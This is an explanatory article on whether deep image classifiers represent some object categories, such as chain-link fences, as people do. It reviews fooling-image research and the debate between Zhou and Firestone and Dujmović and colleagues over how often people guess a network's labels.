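# Whether a deep network could share human-like representations for some object categories but not others

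## What it would mean for a network to share some categories with people

A neural network that labels photographs may represent a few kinds of object, such as chain-link fences and computer keyboards, much as people do, but represent other kinds differently. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) tested this hypothesis as one possible reason why people's guesses about a set of strange synthetic images had matched a network's labels closely on a few images and poorly on most.

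The network is an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Here the list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that in its standard form has 1,000 categories, including bagels, baseballs, penguins and many breeds of dog. The strange pictures are fooling images, which are synthetic images made to raise a network's score for one label (the target category). The network confidently gives a fooling image that label although it is not a picture of the object. The hypothesis matters mostly to psychologists and neuroscientists who use such networks as models of human vision. If a model matches human vision for fences but not for penguins, an average over all categories will hide that difference.

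### From pixels to a confident label

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. The 2025 lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n, use a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The simplest classifier computes one score per category. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, using different weights for each category.

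That works badly for photographs, because moving a fence a few pixels to the left changes nearly every number. A deep network therefore puts many layers between the pixels and the scores. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so a filter for a dark diagonal line, for example, gives a high value wherever the image contains one. Some layers feed a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so exact position matters less. The next layer applies its own filters to those results and can respond to combinations such as two crossing diagonals, and a later layer may respond to a whole lattice of crossings.

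These responses are the network's features, and they are learned in training rather than chosen by a person. Training adjusts AlexNet's 60 million weights, over 1.3 million labelled photographs, so that the score of the right label rises relative to the others. The last layer works like the simple classifier, but it weighs features instead of pixels and gives 1,000 scores. Here, a network's representation of a category means those features together with the weight each one has in that category's score.

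A formula called softmax then turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities. If the score for label *k* is $z_k$, the confidence for that label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the score for chain-link fence is 12 and the other 999 scores are 0. Since $e^{12}$ is about 162,755 and $e^0$ is 1, the confidence is 162,755 divided by 163,754, or about 99.4%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the picture resembles a fence or anything else. Adding 50 to every score wouldn't change the result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. There is no label for "none of these", and the 1,000 confidences have to add up to 1.

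On ordinary photographs, a network's confidence is still informative. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through AlexNet and found a median confidence of 86.7% when the label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence far from the training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so once an input has moved far enough in one direction, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the distance. In the example above, a gap of 6 gives 29% confidence, and a gap of 12 gives 99.4%.

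Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training photographs but still leaves a great deal of room. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the region a classifier assigns to a category may be much larger than the region those photographs occupy. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about softmax output, including Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 complaint that readers often mistake it for the model's confidence. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that the top softmax value tends to be close to one and is particularly unreliable for images unlike the training data. "Confidence" is still the established word for the softmax value, but it means only that number.

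### How Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues looked for images with high confidence by means of an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, using a publicly available copy of AlexNet. The procedure is a loop:

1. The program keeps an archive with one place for each of the 1,000 labels. Each place holds the image with the highest confidence so far for that label.
2. It picks an image from the archive at random and alters it slightly, also at random.
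3. It runs the altered image through the network and reads off the confidence for every label.
4. Wherever the altered image beats the current champion, it takes the champion's place. Then the program returns to step 2.

No person looks at the images along the way, and the only criterion is the network's number.

The images the program produces depend heavily on how it stores them. With direct encoding, it stores three colour values for each of 256 × 256 pixels, starts from random noise and mutates the values independently, at first one in ten of them and later fewer. The results look like television static. With indirect encoding, the program stores a small function, called a "compositional pattern-producing network", that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The function is built from simple parts such as sines and Gaussian curves. Passing the horizontal coordinate through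 a Gaussian gives left-right symmetry, and passing the vertical one through a sine gives a pattern that repeats from top to bottom. Evolution changes the parts, their connections and their weights, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. These images have regular shapes such as stripes, grids and rings.

After 5,000 generations, the indirectly encoded images had a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 categories, about the same as real photographs that the network labels correctly. The directly encoded images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 categories the search found static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

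AlexNet can give a confident label to an image that has no structure, and the gap was largely due to trying too few images. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both procedures and got similar figures for AlexNet at the original settings. When they increased the number of trial images per label for direct encoding from about 8,000 to 50,000, the median rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. For ViT-B/16, a newer transformer network, the smaller number already gave 95.08%. Chain-link fence is one of the categories for which they show examples of such noise.

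Nguyen and colleagues had hoped, with some reason, for recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the same indirect encoding to breed pictures that both people and networks could name, picking by eye the images they liked. When the network alone did the selecting, a person without the label would not assign most of the images to the target category. Many still had some features of the target. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues described a handful as recognisable members of their target category once the viewer knows the label. Among them were the images for the monarch butterfly, the spotlight, the strawberry, the computer keyboard and the chain-link fence.

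Their explanation was that the search only has to produce discriminative features, which set a category apart from the other 999, and not the rest of the object. An image with red stitching can be classified as a baseball without being round, if nothing else in ImageNet has red stitching. For a chain-link fence, the distinguishing feature is the mesh, and a picture of the mesh is very nearly a picture of the fence. That would make the fence image recognisable to people whether or not the network represents fences as they do.

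Confidence also varied by category for reasons that may have little to do with resemblance. Dogs and cats got low confidence scores as a group. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network had seen so many of them that it was harder to fool, or that an image that raised one spaniel's score also raised another's. The second reason follows from the softmax formula. If two labels both score 12 and the other 998 score 0, each of the two gets a confidence of only about 49.8%. So how easily a category yields confident fooling images depends partly on how many similar categories are on the list.

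### What "human-like" could mean

The hypothesis speaks of representing a category in a human-like way, and that phrase covers at least three different claims.

One possible meaning is that people and the network give **the same labels on any image**, so that people would call something a chain-link fence exactly when the network does. Ordinary photographs are a weak test, since two observers who are both usually right will usually agree, however each of them reaches the answer. Fooling images are a much harder test. Taken literally, the claim would be refuted by a single image that the network confidently labels a chain-link fence but in which people see no fence. The static that Gupta and colleagues evolved for that category is an obvious candidate. In practice, researchers measure agreement, the share of answers in which people choose the network's label, and compare it with what random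 choice would give.

Another claim is that **the same features suffice for the label** in the network and in people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence in a category above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are masked. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, subsets that kept confidence at 99% contained on average under 5% of the pixels and look like nonsense to people. Their size varied considerably between categories. This is the kind of unevenness to look for if a network shares only some categories with people, but a larger subset is not necessarily more meaningful.

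Carter and colleagues also found that the subsets are specific to the network. One network labelled its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them. So people's failure to make sense of a network's sufficient pixels is poor evidence of a specifically human difference, because another network fails on them too.

The mesh may be sufficient for both people and the network to identify a fence, while the network also has other sufficient features for "fence" that mean nothing to people. In that case they share a feature but not the category. A search that rewards only confidence will use whichever sufficient feature it finds first, so a fooling image need not contain the shared one. Dujmović and colleagues assumed instead that if the overlap were meaningful, every fooling image for the category would capture the common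 features.

The last claim is that a network and people represent **the same similarities among members** of a category. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Shepard and Chipman (1970), who compared relations among items instead of the items themselves, an approach known as second-order isomorphism. Given a close-up of a fence, a distant view of a fence and a fishing net, people would probably group the two fences together. A network that groups the close-up with the net has a different similarity structure, even if it labels all three correctly. The usual measure is the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a network picks the least similar of three images.

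In practice, one of these claims can be true of a network when another is false. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which the networks that were better at recognising objects often matched human similarity judgments less well. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, interprets the experiments on human guesses as evidence that networks model what people find similar but cannot distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. Such a network would match human similarity judgments but not human labels.

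### Rival accounts of the agreement

Suppose people choose "chain-link fence" for the fence image far more often than chance. If the hypothesis is right, this agreement is due to the category, so it should hold across different images of fences.

A more deflationary account is that people and the network agree about particular images rather than whole categories. Dujmović and colleagues remarked that the fence image simply depicts a fence. Indirect encoding produces thousands of repeating patterns, and because a fence is a repeating pattern, one of them will occasionally be a decent picture of a fence. Nguyen and colleagues' results give this account some support, since separate runs of their search produced different types of image for the same categories. They took this to mean that there are many ways to fool one network about one category. There is no reason for all the resulting images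 to be recognizable to people.

Every category may also mix shared and unshared features. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that fooling images may share core visual features with the things the network labels them as. They also conjectured that visible noise which reliably fools many accurate networks will tend to look to people like its target, and they did not limit this prediction to particular categories. Buckner cites experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) as evidence of unshared features. Networks trained only on misleadingly altered images did well on new natural photographs, and removing the features people cannot perceive made networks harder to fool but less accurate. Those features are therefore useful for recognising real objects, probably including fences.

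In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that most vision networks have both dimensions that recur widely in other networks and dimensions peculiar to themselves. They broke down the similarities that each of 162 networks assigns to photographs of 1,854 kinds of object into 50 dimensions per network, and measured how often each dimension recurs in the other networks. The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy and the other half with 37%, where chance is 33%, a reliable but small difference. A dimension such as "animal" or "food" spans hundreds of categories, so what people and networks share here is not divided by category.

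Finally, the agreement could be an artefact of the test. People in these experiments pick from a short list, and the wrong answers may be easy to rule out. Anyone can see that an orange-yellow blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel without seeing a bagel in it. Zhou and Firestone replied that a network, too, only picks the best label from a list. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, whereas softmax has no way of expressing the difference. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the network's "confidence", but it does less to explain why the network picks its label over 999 others with 99% confidence when people may not pick the same label over even three others.

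The accounts differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Account | Another fooling image for the same category | Foils that share the image's colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Some categories are shared | Agreement stays high for those categories and low for the rest | Little change for the shared categories |
| Agreement belongs to single images | Agreement may vanish, even for chain-link fence | Little change for the few images that depict the object |
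| Every category mixes features | Agreement follows the features in the new image, whatever the category | Agreement falls where the visible feature is common to many categories |
| Artefact of the test | Agreement depends on whether the new image still rules out the foils | Agreement falls to about chance |

Several of these could be true together, for different images. The hypothesis and the mixture account are the hardest to separate, because the proportion of shared features in a mixture can vary by category. If nearly all of the network's features for fences were shared and hardly any of its features for penguins, both accounts would describe it. The way to decide between them is to compare how much agreement varies within a category with how much it varies between categories. Agreement of 80% and 75% on two fence images, against 15% and 10% on two penguin images, would favour the hypothesis.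 Agreement of 90% and 10% on the fences, and 70% and 5% on the penguins, would count heavily against it. The first studies of human guesses used one image per category, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

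## People guessing the labels of fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues called most of their evolved images unrecognizable to people but hadn't tested them on anyone. Zhou and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, had noticed that some of the images make sense once one knows the label, so they tested whether people could pick the network's labels out of a list.

The experiment used 48 indirectly encoded images, the kind with regular shapes, each with a different label from AlexNet. They came from Nguyen and colleagues' paper, which displays them to show how diverse the results were. The mean confidence for the images on display was 99.12%. Because the 48 were picked for variety, they are not a random sample of what the algorithm produces, and it's hard to tell whether this made them easier or harder to recognise than the average fooling image.

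### Four experiments on the same 48 images

For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. They called this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task. Everyone saw all 48 images once, in random order. Excluding people who quit early or spent less than a second per image left between 161 and 185 participants in each experiment. The results were statistically reliable with or without the excluded participants.

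In Experiment 1, participants chose between the network's label for an image and a foil, a label picked at random from those of the other 47 images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They preferred the network's label for 45 of the 48 images and the foil for the other three.

Zhou and Firestone recognised that a random foil might make the task too easy, since colour alone can separate a bagel from a pinwheel. In Experiment 2, they therefore used the network's second choice as the foil ("pretzel" for the bagel image), and people's agreement with the network fell to 62%.

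Experiment 3a put all 48 labels on the screen at once, which lowered the chance level to 1 in 48, or 2.1%. Mean agreement was about 10%. In Experiment 3b, participants saw the same images and labels but were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. Mean agreement was again about 10%.

| Experiment | Labels to choose from | People | Mean agreement | Chance | People above chance | Images above chance |
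|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network's label and a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | Network's first and second choices | 181 | 61.6% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | All 48, guessing the machine's answer | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | All 48, "What is this?" | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% | 81% |

Zhou and Firestone reported the shares of people and images for every experiment, but the mean only for Experiment 1. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the means for the other experiments from the public data.

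Zhou and Firestone concluded from the near-identical results of Experiments 3a and 3b that people's success didn't depend on the instruction to think like a machine. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that works through the same data, gives another possible reading, that participants may have ignored the machine and just said what each image looked like. If so, the data are more useful for comparing representations, because the answers would draw on participants' own categories rather than on their beliefs about machines.

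Mean agreement was also above chance, by 5 to 23 percentage points, in Zhou and Firestone's remaining four experiments, which used television static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise and rendered 3D objects.

### How 88% and 10% describe the same answers

In Experiment 3a, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average person agreed with it on only 10% of the images.

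Someone who picks labels at random will, on average, match the network on one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people with exactly one match, since one match is exactly chance level. By this count, 142 of the 161 people (88%) agreed with the network. The average number of matches was 4.86 out of 48.

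This count gives the same weight to a person who matches the network on 2 of 48 images as to a person who matches it on all 48. If everyone matched it on exactly two images, 100% of people would count as agreeing with the network, but mean agreement would be 4.2%. Dujmović and colleagues found that none of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the network on even half of the images.

To show how lenient the count is, Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score. Each of them picks one of 48 labels at random, 48 times. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

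$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives a 36.4% chance of no matches, 37.2% of one, 18.6% of two and about 6% of three. The chance of two or more matches is 26.4%, and half of the people with exactly one match add another 18.6%. So about 45% of people who can't see the images would count as agreeing with the network.

Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and eLife published the review with their reply. The review has a good answer on this point, which is that Zhou and Firestone's charts put chance at 50% for the share of people, so the true figure of 45% makes their 88% slightly more impressive. The blindfold example shows that 88% can't be read as a rate of agreement, but it doesn't reveal an error in Zhou and Firestone's test.

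Firestone defended the measure with an analogy to dieting. To test the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, you could calculate the average weight loss or count how many dieters lost any weight. The average can mislead if a few people lose a lot and most gain a little. If 95% of people lose something, the diet can't be totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much. Zhou and Firestone wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognizable, and a count of people is enough to do that. In their revised paper, Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the count can show whether agreement is above chance, but not how much agreement there is.

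For the hypothesis about shared categories, the degree of agreement matters more than the number of people who agreed with the network. That number is a poor guide to the degree of agreement because it approaches its maximum even when agreement is low. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% of people would have enough matches to count. The actual figure was 88%, so people must have differed in how often they matched the network, and some probably did little better than random guessing.

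A stricter count includes a person or image only if their individual score is reliably above chance. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* uses 95% confidence intervals for this, which in Experiment 3a means a person needs at least four matches out of 48. By this standard, 81.2% of people and 85.4% of images were above chance in Experiment 1, only 31.3% of people but 54.2% of images in Experiment 2, and 47.4% of people and 60.4% of images in Experiment 3a.

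That last figure looks worse than it is. A person choosing between two labels needs 32 matches out of 48 to pass, and the average in Experiment 2 was 29.6, so most people would fall short even if nearly all of them leaned slightly towards the network's label. The post's code also includes people whom Zhou and Firestone excluded for clicking too fast.

In the first draft of their paper, Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar test on Experiment 3a and reported a figure of 57.76% of people, which they described as a drop from 88%. Firestone objected that the two figures can't be compared directly, because guessing alone would give at most 5% on the stricter measure and 45% on the original one. The objection was correct, and they deleted the comparison.

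### Agreement image by image

A mean agreement of 10% could arise if people agreed with the network a little on every image, or if they agreed a lot on five images and never on the rest. Dujmović and colleagues broke the 48-label results down by image to find out which happened.

Agreement varied widely between images. For 21 of the 48 images in Experiment 3b, people chose the network's label at or below the chance rate. A majority chose it for only one image, the chain-link fence. People chose the network's label less often for the computer keyboard image, but still clearly above chance. That image contains repeating rectangles, which fit a keyboard and quite a few other things. Dujmović and colleagues raised the hypothesis about shared categories to explain this variation.

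For most images, people's answers were spread thinly over many labels. On average, the network's label was the ninth most popular answer in Experiment 3a and the tenth in Experiment 3b. The average rank expected by chance is about 24.5, so these results are far better than chance but still far from recognition. Zhou and Firestone gave a more favourable figure for Experiment 3a: the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Both figures can be true because the network's label ranked very low for a minority of images, which made the average rank worse.

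A flat spread of answers also means that people didn't agree with each other. People mostly don't see anything in particular in these images, so it would be misleading to say that they see one thing and the network another. The disagreement is clearer for a few images where people's answers peak on a label other than the network's.

Dujmović and colleagues proposed that the agreement has two sources. A very small number of images depict their category, so agreement on them is trivial. Others have visible features, such as a colour or a curve, that fit the network's label but also fit many other labels. These features let people rule out some of the labels and guess among the rest. For example, someone can rule out "monarch butterfly" for the "projector" image without seeing a projector in it.

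The images with the highest agreement support the first part of this. According to *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, they were the chain-link fence, the spotlight and the monarch butterfly. Nguyen and colleagues had included all three in a short list of images they described as recognizable given the label, years before anyone collected data from participants.

Dujmović and colleagues concluded that a "subset" of the images largely drives the agreement. Firestone complained in the review that this subset was most of the images: 27 of 48 in Experiment 3b, 41 of 48 in Experiment 1, and close to 70% in Experiments 3a and 3b combined. The authors replied that 27 of 48 is a subset and that they had given the number. This is true but doesn't really address the complaint that the word suggests a small group.

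How small the group is depends on what counts as agreement. In Experiment 3b, the results for the 48 images were as follows:

| What counts as agreement on an image | Images |
|---|---|
| People chose the network's label more often than 1 time in 48 | 39 |
| They did so significantly more often | 27 |
| The network's label was the most popular answer | 10 |
| It was the most popular answer by a clear margin | 8 |
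| A majority of people chose it | 1 |

Firestone relies on the top rows of this table, while the authors rely on the bottom rows. If a network represents a category as people do, people should be able to recognise an image that captures what the network has learned about it. A slight preference for the right label over 47 others is weak evidence that they can, so the lower rows are the relevant test of the hypothesis. Even there, the network's label was the most popular answer for ten images, well above the one or so expected from pure guessing.

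The two sides also disagreed about which experiment to focus on. Firestone thought it uncharitable to concentrate on Experiment 3b, which was meant to be taxing. People often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read all 48 labels, so some of their disagreement with the network's labels may be due to inattention. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they had chosen the 48-label task because its results were the most impressive and because it comes closest to the network's own task of picking one label from a long list. This seems a fair reason, but the point about inattention stands, because a person who never reads "projector" can't choose it, and low agreement that arises this way isn't evidence about the image.

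### What the 2019 paper claimed

Much of the review is about whether the two papers really disagree. Firestone maintained that the 2019 paper had set out to show only that the fooling images are not "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that every reanalysis confirmed this. He quoted a message in which Anh Nguyen, the first author of the original paper on fooling images, apparently conceded the point, writing that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

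Dujmović and colleagues answered that the original paper had said only that such images could be produced, which is still true, and had openly mentioned the recognizable ones. They also quoted stronger language from the 2019 paper, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and the statement that human and machine classification of these images are "robustly related".

Both sides quote accurately. In their discussion, Zhou and Firestone conclude only that there is at least some meaningful similarity in the features that people and networks use, or can use. Mean agreement was above chance in all eight of their experiments, so this conclusion still holds. The phrase "surprisingly universal agreement" referred to the 98% of people who scored above 50% in Experiment 1, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people nearly always gave the network's answer.

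None of these four experiments tests Nguyen and colleagues' more specific claim about people who don't know the labels, because the right label was always on the screen. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily identify the images without some idea of the options.

A more substantial disagreement was about why people agree with the network at all. Firestone wrote that the 2019 paper had itself explained the agreement as educated guessing from superficial features, and that Dujmović and colleagues were presenting this explanation as new. They replied that the 2019 paper had raised it only to reject it. The 2019 paper supports their reading. Zhou and Firestone designed Experiment 2 to see whether people were relying on "very superficial commonalities", and concluded from it that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

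That conclusion depends on whether the network's second choice is a difficult foil for people, which Dujmović and colleagues doubted. The network's confidence in its first choice was generally above 99%, which leaves less than 1% for the other 999 labels together. The second-ranked label may therefore name something that looks nothing like the image. "Pretzel" is a good foil for the bagel image, but the other 47 images may not have equally good ones.

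The scores suggest that the second choices were harder than random foils, though some were harder than others. If people can tell which label is right for some of the images and guess at random on the rest, a score of 74% means they can tell for about 48% of images, and a score of 62% means about 23%. Some of that 23% may reflect deeper features, and the rest could be images where the second choice was a bad fit.

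### Foils that share the image's features

In their Experiment 1, Dujmović and colleagues tested the guessing explanation with foils that people can't rule out from superficial features. They showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, each with four labels. For half of the participants, they picked the three foils at random from the labels of the other images. For the other half, they searched the 1,000 ImageNet categories for foils that seemed to share a visible feature with the image.

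The network classifies one of the ten images, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. The look-alike foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can appear with a glowing orange curve. The curve alone gives a person no reason to prefer any of the four labels, but someone who sees a volcano in the image should easily choose "volcano".

Mean agreement was 49.8% with random foils and 28.5% with look-alike foils, where chance is 25%. The 3.5-point margin over chance is statistically reliable (p = 0.0034) but amounts to about one extra match for every three people. The network had classified each of these images with more than 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 options that included all the foils. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that the features in these images let the network single out one category but only let people narrow the choice to a group of categories.

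To estimate roughly how much of the agreement this narrowing down could produce, suppose that people can rule out half of the 48 labels for every image but cannot tell which of the other 24 is right.

- **With one random foil**, the foil is among the ruled-out labels 24 times out of 47, and people then choose correctly. Otherwise they flip a coin. That gives 24/47 + ½ × 23/47, or about 76%. The actual figure was 74%.
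- **With three random foils**, people guess among the network's label and whichever foils they can't rule out. Averaged over all the possible draws, that gives 47%. The actual figure was 49.8%.
- **With three look-alike foils**, there is nothing to rule out, which gives 25%. The actual figure was 28.5%.
- **With all 48 labels**, people guess among 24, which gives 4.2%. The actual figure was 10%.

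The first three predictions are surprisingly close for such a crude assumption. The last is too low, probably because people more or less recognise a handful of the images, such as the chain-link fence. Those images make little difference to a score of 76%, but they can easily double a score of 4%. So an agreement of 74% requires very little resemblance between an image and its label. It requires some, because people couldn't rule out any labels if the images shared no visible features with the categories. But those features could be as general as "orange" or "striped", which would each apply to dozens of categories.

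Firestone's main objection to the experiment was that it came close to "double-dipping". The experimenters, who see images much as their subjects do, picked the foils that looked best to them and then found that other people thought those foils looked good too. Zhou and Firestone had also never claimed that people would rank the network's label first among all 1,000, and their Experiment 2 had already shown that closer foils lower agreement.

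Dujmović and colleagues agreed that double-dipping was a danger and had tried to limit it by avoiding foils related in meaning to the network's label. They allowed "parallel bars" but not "basketball" for the baseball image, and excluded "acoustic guitar" for the electric guitar. Firestone suspected that leaving out "basketball" helped Dujmović and colleagues' case, since few people would confuse the two balls by sight. But an acoustic guitar would have been a very tempting wrong answer for an image of an electric one, so the rule probably worked against them at least as often. Dujmović and colleagues also accepted that agreement might not be close to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels, and said they were not claiming that it would be.

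Hand-picked foils are a fair test of whether people recognise an image. If people saw a volcano in the orange curve, few would choose "table lamp", however carefully someone had picked it. But hand-picked foils give a much weaker measure of how much people agree with the network, because an experimenter can lower the score for an unrecognised image by finding better foils. Random foils tend to raise the score instead. An earlier conference paper, *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), had already reported that agreement can range from well below chance to well above it, depending on which images and labels the experimenter chooses.

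One way around the problem is to take the alternative label from a second network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images that two networks confidently put in different categories, and asked people to choose between those two labels. All four networks in the study had been trained against small adversarial changes. On images made so that it would disagree with another network, each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The majority choice of other participants matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the images were not meaningless to people. On images made so that two other networks would disagree, all four networks matched people's choices more often than chance, but less often than other participants did.

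Reznik and colleagues deliberately avoided unrecognizable images. They argued that a classifier learns to distinguish object categories from each other, not objects from non-objects, so its answer to a meaningless pattern is only indirect evidence of where it draws the boundaries between categories. A similar argument could apply to the flat answers in Experiment 3b.

The choice of the ten images also matters. Dujmović and colleagues said in their reply that they drew them at random from the 48, then checked for images that plainly depict their category, like the chain-link fence. The ten were otherwise fairly typical. Their mean agreement in Experiment 3b was 7.87%, not significantly different from the 9.96% for the full set, and agreement was above chance for nine of them. Agreement still varied between images, and with random foils it reached 75% for the "tile roof" image.

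Excluding the fence image made sense in a study of images that are supposed to be uninterpretable. But that image suggested the hypothesis, and it is the one for which the hypothesis most clearly predicts that look-alike foils, such as "honeycomb" or "window screen", would make little difference. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% is good evidence that people were guessing on images like the volcano, but it doesn't show whether people and the network share a representation of fences.

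## A second fooling image for the same category

Zhou and Firestone used only one image per category, so their data can't show whether the high agreement on the chain-link fence is due to the category or to that particular image. In their Experiment 2, Dujmović and colleagues therefore showed people a different fooling image for the same category.

They reasoned that if the network represents fences as people do, any image it confidently labels a fence should contain the features people associate with fences. People should then recognise the second image about as often as the first.

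### Ten categories, two images each

Nguyen and colleagues had generated five fooling images for each label in Zhou and Firestone's experiment. Dujmović and colleagues used the same ten of these labels as in their experiment on foils. They already knew that agreement on the displayed images for these labels varied widely, from about 5% for one image to 59% for another when people chose from ten fixed labels in *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images*.

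A group of 100 people voted on which images to use in the new experiment. They saw all five images for a category and picked the one that looked most like a member of the category and the one that looked least like it. The images with the most votes in each direction went into the main experiment.

Two new groups of 100 people then took the test. One group saw the ten "best" images and the other the ten "worst". Each image came with the network's label and three foils drawn at random from Zhou and Firestone's 48 labels, so chance accuracy was 25%. The network's confidence was equally high for both sets, at more than 99%.

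| Comparison | Direction | *t* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best images against chance | Above | 20.12 | 2.01 |
| Worst images against chance | Below | 10.58 | 0.99 |
| Best images against worst images | Best higher | 22.28 | 3.15 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, and 3.15 is nearly four times that.

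These statistics also allow a rough estimate of mean agreement. In the experiment on foils, the standard deviation of people's scores was about 12 percentage points in one group and 16 in the other. If scores for the best images varied by a similar amount, mean agreement was between 49% and 57% for those images and, given the effect sizes, about 11% to 15% for the worst images.

If a picture suggested nothing, people would choose among the four labels at random and agree with the network 25% of the time. For the worst images, people therefore chose the network's label less often than chance, presumably because the colours and shapes fitted the foils better. This is striking because random foils tend to make agreement easy.

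In their reply to the reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues report that the original "tile roof" image had 75% agreement with random foils, while the alternative image had about 17%. With 100 people per image, the margin of error on 17% is about 7 points either way, so agreement on even this single image is probably below chance. They add that many of the other categories showed the same pattern.

The results for individual categories matter more here than the averages. If agreement on the worst images were 7% for nine categories and 85% for the tenth, the average would be 14.8%, well below chance, even though the tenth category behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Dujmović and colleagues therefore also charted agreement for each category separately. They found no evidence of a subset of categories in which agreement stayed above chance whichever image people saw.

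The very large *t* values can make the finding seem more general than it is. All three tests treat people as the sample, so they are convincing evidence that another 100 people would respond in much the same way to the same images, but the sample size for a conclusion about categories is ten.

### Which ten categories?

Five of the ten appear by name in the paper or the published review: volcano, baseball, penguin, tile roof and electric guitar.

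The chain-link fence image was almost certainly not among the ten. Dujmović and colleagues explain in their reply that they drew the ten images at random from the 48 and then checked for images that plainly depict their category, giving the fence as an example. They probably did include the computer keyboard, though the evidence is not conclusive. They give "most like a computer keyboard" as an example of what they asked in the vote, and they mention that they avoided including both a keyboard and a remote control.

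The missing fence matters more here than in the experiment on foils, because the fence category has the best chance of passing. The same check would probably have removed the spotlight and the monarch butterfly too, if the random draw had produced them. Tile roof was a reasonable substitute, given the high agreement on its first image, but its failure is only weak evidence that the fence would have failed too.

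Even ten failures in ten randomly chosen categories would leave room for many shared ones among ImageNet's 1,000. If a share *s* of all categories were human-like, the probability of finding none in a random ten would be about

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-s)^{10}$$

If the network shared 1% of its categories with people, an experimenter would miss all of them 90% of the time. With 5% shared, this would happen 60% of the time, and with 10%, 35% of the time. The probability only falls below 5% when about 26% of categories are shared. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a network that shares half of its categories with people, but it's compatible with one that shares 5% or 10%.

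In the paper, Dujmović and colleagues say only that they observed no support for the idea that networks represent even a subset of categories in a way that closely relates to human recognition. In the reply, they go further and say they have shown that agreement "is not robust even for a subset of categories". The data support this stronger claim for most of the ten categories they tested.

### Picking the extremes

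Choosing the best and worst of five images makes a drop in agreement almost inevitable. If agreement within a category follows a bell curve, the highest and lowest of five images will differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. Two images picked at random will differ by only 1.13 on average, and since either is equally likely to be higher, the average drop from the first to the second is zero.

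The comparison is also slightly circular. One group of people decided which image looked most like a penguin, and another group then chose "penguin" more often for that image. This shows that people agree with each other about what looks like a penguin, which was not in question.

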